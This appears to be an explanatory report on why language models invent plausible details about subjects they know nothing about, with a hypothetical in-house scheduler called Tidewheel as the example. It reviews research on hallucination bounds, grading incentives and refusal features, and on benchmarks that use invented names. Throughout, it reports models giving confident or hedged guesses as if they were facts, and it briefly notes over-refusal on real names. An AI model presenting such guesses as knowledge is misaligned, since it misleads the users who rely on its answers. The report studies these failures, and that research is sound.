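Reasoning doesn't fill this gap either. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, it recovered only 5–20% of the facts that models had not encoded. The share is probably lower for Tidewheel, because the Wikipedia subjects in those tests leave more clues elsewhere in the training data. Further training on the firm's documents may not fill the gap, since *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that models barely learned new facts about rarely mentioned entities.

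### Facts without a pattern

A model with no information could say so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain why a base model often won't, with a proof they first published in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the training text contains no errors, and divide all plausible statements into valid ones and errors.
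2. Any language model can also serve as a classifier. To use it that way, one counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors.
3. A model that generates few errors must then be a good classifier. More exactly, its error rate is at least twice its misclassification rate, minus the ratio of valid statements to errors, minus a calibration gap δ. This gap is the difference between how often the model's own output and the training text exceed the threshold.
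4. Pre-training makes δ small. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little probability overall, rescaling those probabilities would reduce its training loss.
5. Some facts have no pattern that a classifier could learn. Spelling has regularities, but nothing about a stranger's name shows whether she was born on 1 April or 29 August. The model therefore misclassifies such statements, and by step 3 it also generates false ones.

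A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would fail at step 4. People who write about someone's birthday usually give the date, so a model trained to imitate their writing will usually give one too.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a birthday will be new to the model. They use a method due to Alan Turing, in which the share of items seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen most of the species on their list only once has probably missed many others.

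Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them (20%) concern people who appear only once. Then about 20% of further questions from the same source will concern people the model has never encountered. A guess at their birthdays is right once in 365 times, which gives an error rate of about 0.2 × 364/365 = 19.9%. The model could have memorised the birthdays of the 200 people seen once, so the errors need not involve them. Their share of the data is only used to estimate how often questions will concern people who are missing from it.

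The calculation counts statements, not people. If the data covered 1,000 people, with 200 appearing once and 800 appearing ten times each, there would be 8,200 statements, and only 2.4% of them would be about people who appear once.

The full theorem also subtracts a correction for sample size. With probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training statements and 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person. For 1,000 statements, the correction is larger than 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing, so the example above only illustrates what happens with a lot of data. If the share seen once stays at 20% and δ is 0, the guarantee grows with N:

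| Training statements (N) | Correction for sample size | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.42 | None |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The answers are random and independent, so one person's birthday is no clue to another's.
- Questions come from the same source as the training data, in the same proportions.
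- The training data contain no errors, and there is only one way to write each fact.
- The model is well calibrated, which is roughly true of base models but often not after post-training.

Errors in the training data would probably make matters worse. The assumption about where questions come from fails for Tidewheel, because employees ask about it regularly but it never appears in the public training data. For a detail that follows no pattern, such as its first release date, almost every specific answer would be wrong, rather than one in five.

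The bound doesn't account for all fabrication. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though scholarly works usually appear in several places, so few should be seen only once in training. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models invent references because they represent the information poorly.

The theorem also does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain, as OpenAI argues in its summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is inevitable, because for any list of models one can construct a set of true answers that each model contradicts at least once. This construction proves that no model can answer every question correctly, but it does not prevent a model from abstaining.

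### When the category carries a pattern

Birthdays are an extreme case, and most properties of a job scheduler are easier to guess. *When Not to Trust Language Models* also found that the answers to some kinds of question are easier to guess. Models were highly accurate on questions about which country something is in, regardless of the subject's popularity, probably because names contain clues. When a question had few possible answers, models often gave the most common one, such as "red" for a colour. A correct answer to an easily guessed question is weak evidence that the model knew the fact.

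Guesses are wrong less often when the facts follow a pattern. Suppose again that 70% of in-house schedulers use exponential backoff, and that the model has learned this from public text. If it gives that answer for every unfamiliar scheduler, it will be wrong 30% of the time, compared with 99.7% for unfamiliar birthdays.

A model that reproduced the variety of real schedulers would be right less often than one that always gave the typical answer. If the typical method accounts for 70% of schedulers and two others for 15% each, a model that names each method as often as it occurs will be right only 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 53.5% of the time, rather than 70%. Training that rewards accuracy should therefore push a model towards giving the typical answer every time, though the arithmetic doesn't show how far this happens in practice.

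### The default answer

Post-training can teach a model to admit ignorance, but it can also teach it to guess. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with target answers. When a question is about something the base model doesn't know, the model has trouble learning the particular answer, but it can still reduce its training loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually get. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess" because it ignores the content of the question. They predicted that the model would give one whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

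To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B several times on the same questions, changing only the target answers. They judged a question's familiarity by how well the model handled it before fine-tuning. One set of questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D, and the other from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA.

| Questions | Target answers for unfamiliar examples | Result on unfamiliar test questions |
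|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Spread evenly over A, B, C and D | Probabilities approached an even spread |
| MMLU | Half B, half C | Probabilities approached half B, half C |
| TriviaQA | The correct answers | More and more wrong answers |
| TriviaQA | "I don't know" | More and more "I don't know" |
| TriviaQA | As many "I don't know" targets, but scattered regardless of familiarity | "I don't know" about as often as on familiar questions |

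On TriviaQA, fine-tuning on correct answers taught the model to give wrong ones, because the unfamiliar examples could teach it only to supply an answer of the right type. The last two models were trained on the same number of admissions of ignorance, but only the one trained to give them for unfamiliar questions learned when to use them.

Changing the rewards had a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where the model receives a score for each answer. A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but abstained when abstaining scored 0.

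Llama 2 7B is a small, old model, and the test questions were of the same kind as the fine-tuning questions. The blind guess also doesn't depend on the question, whereas an answer about Tidewheel depends on its being a job scheduler. The finding still suggests how schema-driven answers could become a habit. If fine-tuning examples include many detailed answers about subjects the base model had never encountered, the model may learn to give a detailed answer even when it doesn't know the subject, and the subject's category is the obvious source for the details. Nobody has shown this for a current assistant the way Kang and colleagues showed it for exam questions.

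### What grading rewards

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p − λ(1 − p)

This is above 0, the score for abstaining, when p > λ/(1 + λ). The table applies the rule to a random birthday and to the two guesses about Tidewheel, using the invented figures of 70% for exponential backoff and 28% for exponential backoff with three attempts.

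| Penalty λ | Guessing pays when p is above | Random birthday | Exponential backoff | Backoff with three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.003 | +0.70 | +0.28 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.99 | +0.40 | −0.44 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −2.99 | −0.20 | −1.88 |

When a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", a model raises its expected score by making any guess that could be right, even a guess at someone's birthday. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but its rubric suggested that admitting ignorance might score lower than an answer rated fair despite containing a hallucination.

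Kalai and colleagues showed how such grading can count against a useful fix. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. The fix was to have a model answer each question twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. The published scores imply that this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of all questions, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. All four models lost accuracy, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would have ranked them lower even though they made fewer errors. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the fix raised all four scores.

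A penalty discourages wild guesses more than typical ones. At λ = 1, stating that Tidewheel uses exponential backoff still raises the expected score, because the guess is probably true. The score depends only on whether the statement is correct, not on whether the model had any information about Tidewheel. Training methods that score answers this way can therefore reduce errors and still leave a model presenting general facts about schedulers as facts about a particular one.

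### Do benchmarks and ratings cause the guessing?

The SimpleQA experiment shows that an incentive exists, but not that developers act on it. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every SimpleQA question and got more than three-quarters wrong, yet scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often abstained. OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, although most benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining.

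Guessing can also arise without a benchmark. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers was enough to produce it. Benchmarks may still help explain why developers have not removed it.

A model also has to estimate its own chance of being right before it can respond sensibly to a penalty. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in each question, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the fix, so they would have scored higher by abstaining every time. Models trained under such rules might learn to judge the risk better, but this experiment only changed the prompts.

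Human ratings are another possible cause. Post-training often uses a reward model trained to predict which of two answers people will judge better. If raters prefer full, confident answers, the reward model will learn to score those answers higher. Mohsin and colleagues link overconfidence to this kind of training, but they attribute it to right-or-wrong grading, and their paper synthesises other research and doesn't include an experiment with raters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. The charts are consistent with the idea that ratings encourage overconfidence, but they can't separate the effect of raters' preferences from other effects of the training.

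The same paper also cites contrary research, in which training on human feedback reduced false statements such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Both effects could be real, because a rater can recognise a familiar misconception but usually can't check how an unknown company's scheduler behaves. Reward models have a similar weakness. When Kang and colleagues trained one on data where all the unfamiliar examples had correct answers, it increasingly rated wrong answers to unfamiliar questions as correct.

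None of these explanations accounts for the word "likely". If graders mark answers only right or wrong, "Tidewheel likely uses exponential backoff" would usually earn the same point as the sentence without the hedge. Kalai and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover hedging, since it sorts replies only into right, wrong and abstaining. Raters may like hedged guesses because they sound modest and still give a full answer, but this is a conjecture. Researchers could test it by showing raters the same unsupported detail with and without the hedge, alongside a plain admission that the model has no information.

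## How a model arrives at a plausible value without the fact

A question about Tidewheel contains clues besides the name, and a model can use them to build a specific answer. To see how, researchers look inside models whose weights they can access. Such a model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state or representation. Researchers can overwrite or block some of these numbers and run the model again to find out which ones an answer depends on.

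### Recall, heuristics and guesswork

The same correct answer can come about in different ways. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". It may have learned where the author was born, or only that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden. Working with GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2, they collected examples of three ways to complete a fact:

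- In exact recall, the model gives the correct answer under several rewordings of the question. The subject is popular enough on Wikipedia for the model to have memorised the fact, and no surface clue points to the answer.
- In heuristic recall, the answer also survives rewording, but the subject is an invented name, so there was no fact to memorise. The clue may lie in the name (a Korean-sounding one suggests South Korea) or in the rest of the sentence ("was born in" can favour London whatever the name).
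- In guesswork, the answer is of the right type, such as a city, but does not hold up when the wording changes.

Saynova and colleagues then garbled the subject's name inside the model, which made the original answer less probable, and restored the hidden states one place at a time to see where the probability recovered. For exact recall, it recovered mainly in the middle layers at the last token of the name, where earlier research had located stored facts. For guesses, it recovered mainly in the late layers at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. For heuristic recall, no single place was decisive.

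One experiment blocked attention, the mechanism that carries information from one token to another, so that the end of the prompt could no longer draw on the subject's name. The probability of an exactly recalled answer fell by about 80% and that of a guess by about 40%, while heuristic answers hardly changed. Heuristic answers seem to form in the late layers, with little help from anything the model has stored about the subject.

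These differences are easy to miss. When the researchers mixed the three kinds in equal parts, the average looked like exact recall, although two-thirds of the examples were something else. Of 1,209 correct answers that earlier studies had used to locate stored facts, they judged that 510 probably relied on heuristics and that another 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. Their own sorting is imperfect because their filters for surface clues miss some cases. All three models are also old.

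A model can use a heuristic for one detail of Tidewheel and guess at another, even in the same sentence. A model that names exponential backoff however the question is worded is probably using a heuristic, while one that gives three attempts in one reply and five in the next is guessing. Consistency distinguishes a heuristic from a guess, but not from knowledge.

### One map for many subjects

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, propose a source for the plausible value. They build on earlier research into relations, such as "is in the constellation", that link a subject (a star) to an object (a constellation). For some relations, one formula turns the model's representation of any subject into a good approximation of its representation of the object:

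ô = Ws + b

Here s is the list of numbers for the subject, and ô is the predicted list for the object. W is a grid of weights and b is a list of numbers, and both are the same for every subject. Mathematicians call this an affine map, and Lu and colleagues call a relation linear to the extent that such a map fits it.

A formula can be applied to any list of numbers, including one that represents an invented star, whereas a lookup table would have no entry for that star. If the model uses something similar to this formula, it can produce something like a constellation even for an invented star. Lu and colleagues suggest that this makes hallucination easy for linear relations. For other relations, the model has to rely more on information about the particular subject. When it has none, it doesn't readily produce a candidate answer and is more likely to decline.

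To score linearity, they fitted W and b on 75% of the known pairs for each relation and tested the map on the rest:

Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. If the subject's representation has a cosine of 0.05 with the true object's, and the map's prediction has a cosine of 0.90, the map has added 0.85. Testing on unseen pairs matters because each list has more numbers than there are training pairs, so countless maps would fit the training pairs perfectly.

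The hallucination test SyntHal has 15 relations with 200 questions each, all about invented subjects. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible matches for only 5 of the 3,000 questions. The models had to answer in one short phrase. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the replies into refusals and hallucinations, and its labels matched a manual check of 200 replies. Any specific value counted as a hallucination, even if it was hedged.

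| Model | Average hallucination rate | Correlation with linearity (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-IT | 63.5% | .66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.5% | .58 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 48.0% | .84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.1% | .60 |

Each correlation compares the 15 relations within one model. The pattern also appeared in two larger Mistral models, one with 24 billion weights (r = .90) and one with 123 billion (r = .58).

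The relation between a star and its constellation is highly linear (Δcos = 0.92), and when asked about the invented star Bolo-03459, a model answered "Scorpius", which is a real constellation. The relation between a company and its chief executive is much less linear (0.62). Models refused more often on relations like this one, but one still named "Golan Vekstein", who also seems to be fictional, as head of the invented Dalete Systems.

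The same difference appeared in questions about real subjects. Lu and colleagues collected 13,960 answers that didn't match the reference answer, and 81% of them were plausible, meaning real things of the right type. The share was higher for more linear relations (r = .75 to .82). These are the errors readers are least likely to catch, since a wrong answer that names a real constellation doesn't look wrong. But models also answered questions about real subjects correctly more often on linear relations, so the structure that may produce convincing errors also seems to help with correct answers.

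### What the correlation leaves open

Lu and colleagues did not show that the map causes the hallucinations. They fitted it on real stars and compared how well it fit with how the model behaved on invented ones. They never applied the map to the representation of Bolo-03459 to see whether it produced Scorpius, and they never disabled anything like the map inside a model to see whether the answers stopped.

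The number of likely answers, rather than linearity, may explain the result. There are only 88 official constellations, but a chief executive could have almost any name. A relation with few common answers is easier to fit with a linear map and also easier to guess. The researchers tried six statistical controls for this, and linearity remained a significant predictor under five. It was not significant under the sixth (p = .088), which estimated the effective number of answers by giving less weight to rare ones. With only 15 relations, the two explanations are hard to separate.

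The instructions also had a large effect. Without the demand for a short phrase, Llama's hallucination rate fell from 20.5% to 0.1%, and Qwen's from 87.1% to 27.2%. When the prompt told the models to answer only if they knew, and otherwise to reply "I don't know", no model's rate exceeded 4%. The rates in the table therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model. Because every subject in that test was invented, the result doesn't show how many correct answers about real subjects the cautious prompt would have suppressed.

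*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, suggests that linearity is not mainly a property of the relation. The study covered 28 relations in the open model Olmo-3-7B. A map reproduced the model's own answer 87.5% of the time for countries' capitals but only 7.5% for people's fathers. The researchers could largely predict such differences from what the model was likely to produce after the neutral phrase "is known for", without reference to the relation (rank correlation 0.74). A map therefore tends to work when the answer is already prominent in the subject's representation.

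An invented subject has no such answer to offer, but the mathematics of the map suggests what could take its place. Rohweder and colleagues built theirs from a handful of reference subjects, and it has two parts:

f(s) ≈ average of f(sᵢ) + β × average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

Here f is the model's computation, the sᵢ are the reference subjects, Jᵢ describes how a small change in subject i would change the output, and β is a scaling factor the researchers choose. The first part is the average output for the reference subjects, so it is the same whatever subject the question is about. The second part depends on how the subject of the question differs from the reference subjects. Unless β amplifies the second part, the first dominates, and the map returns much the same object for every subject.

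This has the same form as the angler's estimate of a fish, which can be rewritten as category mean + w × (trace − category mean). If the representation of an unknown name contains little information about the relation, the second term should add little, and the model should give the typical answer. The formula would then express a schema's default value mathematically. This is a conjecture, because Rohweder and colleagues tested real subjects and the formula only approximates what a model does.

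They also found signs that a map looks better than it is when a question has few possible answers. Maps did better than expected on questions such as which continent a landmark is on. When the question was which university a person attended, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, which a map can get right without any information about the person. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) likewise found that such maps extract broad properties rather than distinct relations. For example, the maps for the country of a capital and the country of a food both extract a general "country of" property.

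### Refusal as a default

A model could still decline to answer after arriving at a plausible value. Several studies have found internal signals that affect this decision.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested Gemma 2 models on the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. The misspelled name "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-name feature. The features that best separated known from unknown names worked for all four kinds of name and were in the middle layers.

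Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the smaller chat model made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing the feature's direction from the weights sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature only slightly affected refusals overall, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The unknown-name feature also reduced attention to the name in the parts of the model that retrieve facts about it, so the feature seems to weaken recall as well as encourage refusal.

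The features came from the base model but affected the chat model, which suggests that fine-tuning repurposed an existing signal. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions were about twice the size of the hidden states they altered, so they are better evidence of what the features can do under strong manipulation than of what they do in an ordinary reply.

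Anthropic's researchers reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Features associated with being unable to answer are active by default whenever a user asks something. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates known-answer features that suppress these defaults, and the model answers. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model declines to say because the unfamiliar name does not trigger this suppression. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. Without the chat format, it called him a pickleball player even with no intervention, as would be expected from a model that is only continuing text.

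The mechanism misfires when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper in his field that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the known-answer features, and when the researchers inhibited those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When asked the same question about a less famous researcher, it declined without any intervention. These are case studies of a few prompts, and activating the unknown-name features failed to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

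Other models may have a weaker default or none. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested name recognition in a panel of models. Some often refused when a name was obscure, while others always wrote a confident biography.

### Familiarity is not knowledge

A model can register a name as familiar and still give a wrong answer about it. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, which extends Ferrando and colleagues' work beyond English, reports that in Arabic the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering its familiarity features worked on this wrong answer as it did on correct ones.

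Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) make the challenge more general in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, arguing that internal signals mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored associations, true or false. To test this, they gave Llama-3-8B 12,293 facts to complete, blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer associated if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, as when a model places Barack Obama's birth in Chicago, a city that often appears alongside him in the training data. They called it unassociated if it depended on the name less, as when a model places the birth of the unknown Brenda Johnston in Portland.

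| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | Correct | Wrong, associated | Wrong, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct recall. Unassociated errors looked different, partly because the researchers had sorted answers by how much they depended on the name. But the errors also differed in a way the researchers had not used for sorting. Late in the network, the hidden states at the end of the prompt were more similar to one another for unassociated errors (average cosine similarity about 0.5) than for correct answers (about 0.2). Little information came from the name, so the shared wording of the questions seems to have had the most influence on these states.

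Tidewheel is even more obscure than the least popular subjects in this study, so a guess about it should belong with the unassociated errors. That helps anyone trying to detect such guesses from inside the model. It also means that an answer detached from the name can still depend heavily on the category named in the question, so the unassociated errors are not random.

Signals of familiarity can also become outdated. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they could answer a question correctly, then compared their replies with their performance. In Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, the signal behind this judgement was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the layers, whereas earlier research had located stored facts about a third of the way through. The judgement therefore seems to be a separate, later step.

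Fu and colleagues then taught seven models new facts. All seven answered more questions correctly, but six became worse at telling which questions they could answer. The 3-billion-weight Qwen model improved from 39% to 51% correct. Before the training, it rated a question it could answer above one it couldn't 74% of the time. Afterwards it did so 52% of the time, barely better than chance. If a freight firm fine-tuned a model on Tidewheel's manual, the model could likewise answer more questions about the scheduler correctly but become worse at telling which ones it couldn't answer.

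Longer reasoning does not necessarily correct the judgement either. As a Qwen model wrote out solutions to mathematics problems, its estimate of whether it could solve them moved closer to a firm yes or a firm no. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own final judgement, not with whether the solution was correct, so the growing certainty may or may not have been justified.

### The scheduler question, step by step

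None of these studies traced how a model answers a question about private software. The table combines their findings into a possible route from the question "How does Tidewheel retry failed jobs?" to the answer "Tidewheel likely uses exponential backoff".

| Step | What may happen | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name | The model finds almost nothing to associate with "Tidewheel" | Shown for obscure subjects in small open models, but not for software |
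| 2. Familiarity | The unfamiliar name favours a refusal | Shown by intervention in Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| 3. Override | The familiar topic of retrying failed jobs suppresses the refusal | Conjecture |
| 4. Category | The rest of the question identifies a job scheduler and shapes the answer | Partly shown: wording matters more when the name contributes little, but in short completions |
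| 5. Default value | Late layers favour exponential backoff because it is typical | Partly shown: late layers matter for guesses, but the role of a shared map is conjecture |
| 6. Wording | The model attaches the value to Tidewheel and adds "likely" | Conjecture: none of these experiments traced a hedge |

The least certain part of this explanation is how the model's refusal is overridden. In the Karpathy example, a familiar name suppressed the refusal and led to a wrong answer. "Tidewheel" is not a familiar name, so the topic would have to suppress the refusal instead. Anthropic's researchers thought that familiar topics could also do this, but the cases they traced depended on people's names.

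A model may also have no tendency to refuse that must be overridden before it guesses. Some models rarely refuse, and instructions can weaken the tendency in others. Qwen's hallucination rate on the same invented subjects ranged from 87.1% to zero depending only on the prompt. An employee who asks for a one-line answer about Tidewheel may make a guess more likely.

The default value is easier to explain, because both accounts of Lu and colleagues' results lead to the same prediction. Schedulers retry jobs in a few common ways, so a model could arrive at exponential backoff through a shared map or simply because there are few likely answers. The name of Tidewheel's maintainer is more like a chief executive's name, which has no obvious default. If the findings carry over, a model will make up Tidewheel's retry method more readily than its maintainer's name, and the made-up method will be harder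 to recognise as a guess.

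## How to test a model on subjects it cannot know

To measure how often a model fills gaps from a schema, a tester needs questions that the model has no information to answer. Questions about Tidewheel would work, but only the freight firm could check the answers, so researchers more often use invented names. If no disease is called "hemophilia lymphoma", a model that lists its symptoms has made them up, and the tester can tell without an answer key.

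In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 62,000 names and tested 21 models on all or some of them. Testers can follow the same procedure in other fields, and the results show where it can go wrong.

### Inventing the names

A tester first collects real names from the field. Jung and Gonen used 17 sources, including medical datasets, science glossaries, a list of English legal terms and event records from the Wikidata database. They treated terms, such as "nuclear chemistry", separately from entities, such as a particular conference or election.

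They then recombined the parts. To make a new term, they replaced half the words in a real one, sometimes with a blend of two other words. For example, they blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", and so turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". To make a new entity, they joined a common phrase to a rarer one from the same category. For example, they joined "Methods in", which is common in conference names, to "Intelligent Human" to make "Methods in Intelligent Human". Names made this way still suggest a category, whereas a random string of letters would give a model nothing to guess from.

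The next step is to check that nobody already uses the names. Jung and Gonen searched Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers, code and books, and discarded every name they found there. This left 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities.

The search can still miss real things, because Dolma contains nothing written after 2023 and an exact-match search misses anything published under a slightly different name. One term left after the search is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug, so a doctor could reasonably take the term to mean a skin inflammation that the drug causes. A tester with a few hundred names can also search the web and ask a specialist to read the list.

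The names also have to sound real. Two fluent English speakers rated a sample, and their ratings did not differ significantly between invented terms and rare real ones. But the sample included only 50 terms, so the comparison could easily have missed a small difference. The raters did find the invented entities less specific than real ones. Some entities are also absurd, such as "triathlon at the Shooting Championships" and "Delta Air train crash". A model could reject these for their absurdity alone, so a rejection may not show that it can detect gaps in its knowledge.

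### Questions that take existence for granted

Jung and Gonen asked models "Is this a real term?", which leaves open whether the thing exists, and "What does this term mean?", which presupposes that it does. They also asked when and where the thing originated. They counted a reply as a hallucination if the model did not abstain.

Across the six models given the full test, the hallucination rate was 16.2% on questions about whether something existed and 33.4% on questions about what it meant. The models' overall rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

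The gap was especially large for Gemma 3 12B. On a subset of 1,060 terms, it treated 33.3% as real when asked directly but explained 87.3% when asked what they meant. It therefore explained at least 54% of the terms despite not accepting them as real when asked directly. The model could apparently tell that something was wrong with many of these names, but it still explained them when the question assumed they were real.

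Testing a model with only one type of question can give a misleading result. When asked about the same terms, Llama 3.1 8B had a hallucination rate of 26.4% for meanings but 0.9% for dates. Questions about what a term is used for, where its name comes from and what it relates to also led to more hallucination than questions about dates and places. Jung and Gonen suggest that this is because a wider range of answers would sound plausible. "How does Tidewheel retry failed jobs?" assumes that Tidewheel exists and asks for an explanation, so it resembles the questions that models handled worst.

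The questions should also match how people will use the model. On Lu and colleagues' SyntHal questions, permission to say "I don't know" alone lowered every model's confabulation rate to 4% or less. A tester who includes that permission in the prompt will therefore learn little about the answers employees will get when they leave it out.

### Real names and a reliable judge

A model that refused every question would get a perfect score on invented names, so the test also needs real ones. Jung and Gonen added common names, with at least 500 matches in Dolma, and rare names, with at most 15. A good model should abstain on the invented names and answer questions about the common ones. Many models distinguished between the two. But the three that abstained most on invented names (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more on common ones, so some of their abstentions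 on invented names were probably over-refusal.

Jung and Gonen had many free-form replies to mark, so they used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether each one abstained. To check this judge, they had four people label 120 replies. The judge agreed with the other labelers at least as often as any one person did.

Even an accurate judge can distort a low rate of invention. Suppose a model invents an answer to 2% of questions and abstains on the rest, and the judge mislabels 5% of inventions and 5% of abstentions. The reported rate will be 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.8%, more than three times the true rate. A tester should have people check a sample of the replies to estimate both kinds of error.

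The judge also needs a definition of abstention. In PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen count a reply as abstention if the model admits ignorance, asks for context or answers about a similar name instead. They also count two kinds of reply that are close to schema-driven confabulation. In one, the model splits the name into parts and guesses what the whole might mean. In the other, it declines to give the requested detail but still treats the thing as real, for example by saying that the concept has no particular date of origin. PhantomBench's rates may therefore understate schema-driven confabulation. SyntHal counted even hedged guesses as hallucinations, so its rates are not comparable with PhantomBench's.

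An abstention can also contain false claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 23 made specific claims about related subjects. Of these 23, 11 included something false or non-existent, which is 17% of all 64. A model might say it has no information about Tidewheel and then misdescribe a well-known scheduler. The judge should therefore decide separately whether a reply abstains and whether its other claims are true.

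### Larger, reasoning and specialised models

One might expect bigger or more specialised models to be better at recognising an invented name, but the results were mixed.

| Models compared | Difference | Questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3: 1.7B, 14B, 32B | Size | Meaning of terms | 22.8%, 8.0%, 13.7% |
| Llama 3: 8B, 70B | Size | Meaning of terms | 26.4%, 50.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B: low, medium | Reasoning effort | Meaning of terms | 54.8%, 41.0% |
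| Gemma 3 4B, MedGemma 4B | Medical training | Medical terms, four question types | 90.1%, 47.2% |
| Mistral 7B, BioMistral 7B | Medical training | Medical terms, four question types | 66.8%, 76.0% |
| Mistral 7B, SaulLM-7B | Legal training | Legal terms, four question types | 63.8%, 89.7% |

In the Qwen 3 family, larger models generally made up answers less often, up to 14 billion parameters, but the rate rose again at 32 billion. It rose most, from 16.1% to 43.1%, on questions about where invented entities were located or took place. Models in a family may also differ in their post-training, so size may not be the cause.

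The reasoning models did well when asked whether something existed but badly when the question assumed that it did. At low effort, GPT-OSS-20B accepted 4.1% of invented terms as real but gave a place of origin for 72.7% of the invented terms. Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more, but they did not compare the same model with and without reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B invented less at medium effort than at low effort, but this result is uncertain because the model often ran out of tokens before answering at medium effort, and the rates include only finished answers.

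Specialist training helped in one case and hurt in two. It may have hurt because a specialised model has seen more of the field's vocabulary, so an invented combination of those words produces a stronger signal of familiarity. That would fit the evidence that such signals can suppress a refusal, but nobody has tested this explanation on these models.

Most of the 21 models are small, and all are now old. The strongest was probably Gemini 2.5 Pro, which explained 35.0% of the invented terms when asked what they meant.

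### Whether invented names can stand in for obscure ones

Invented names are convenient for testing, but most users ask about things that exist. To see whether models treat the two alike, Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates in 64 settings (eight models, four question types and two sets of names). The rates for invented names correlated at .755 with those for rare real names, but at only .322 with those for common ones. Most models also abstained in similar ways for invented and rare names.

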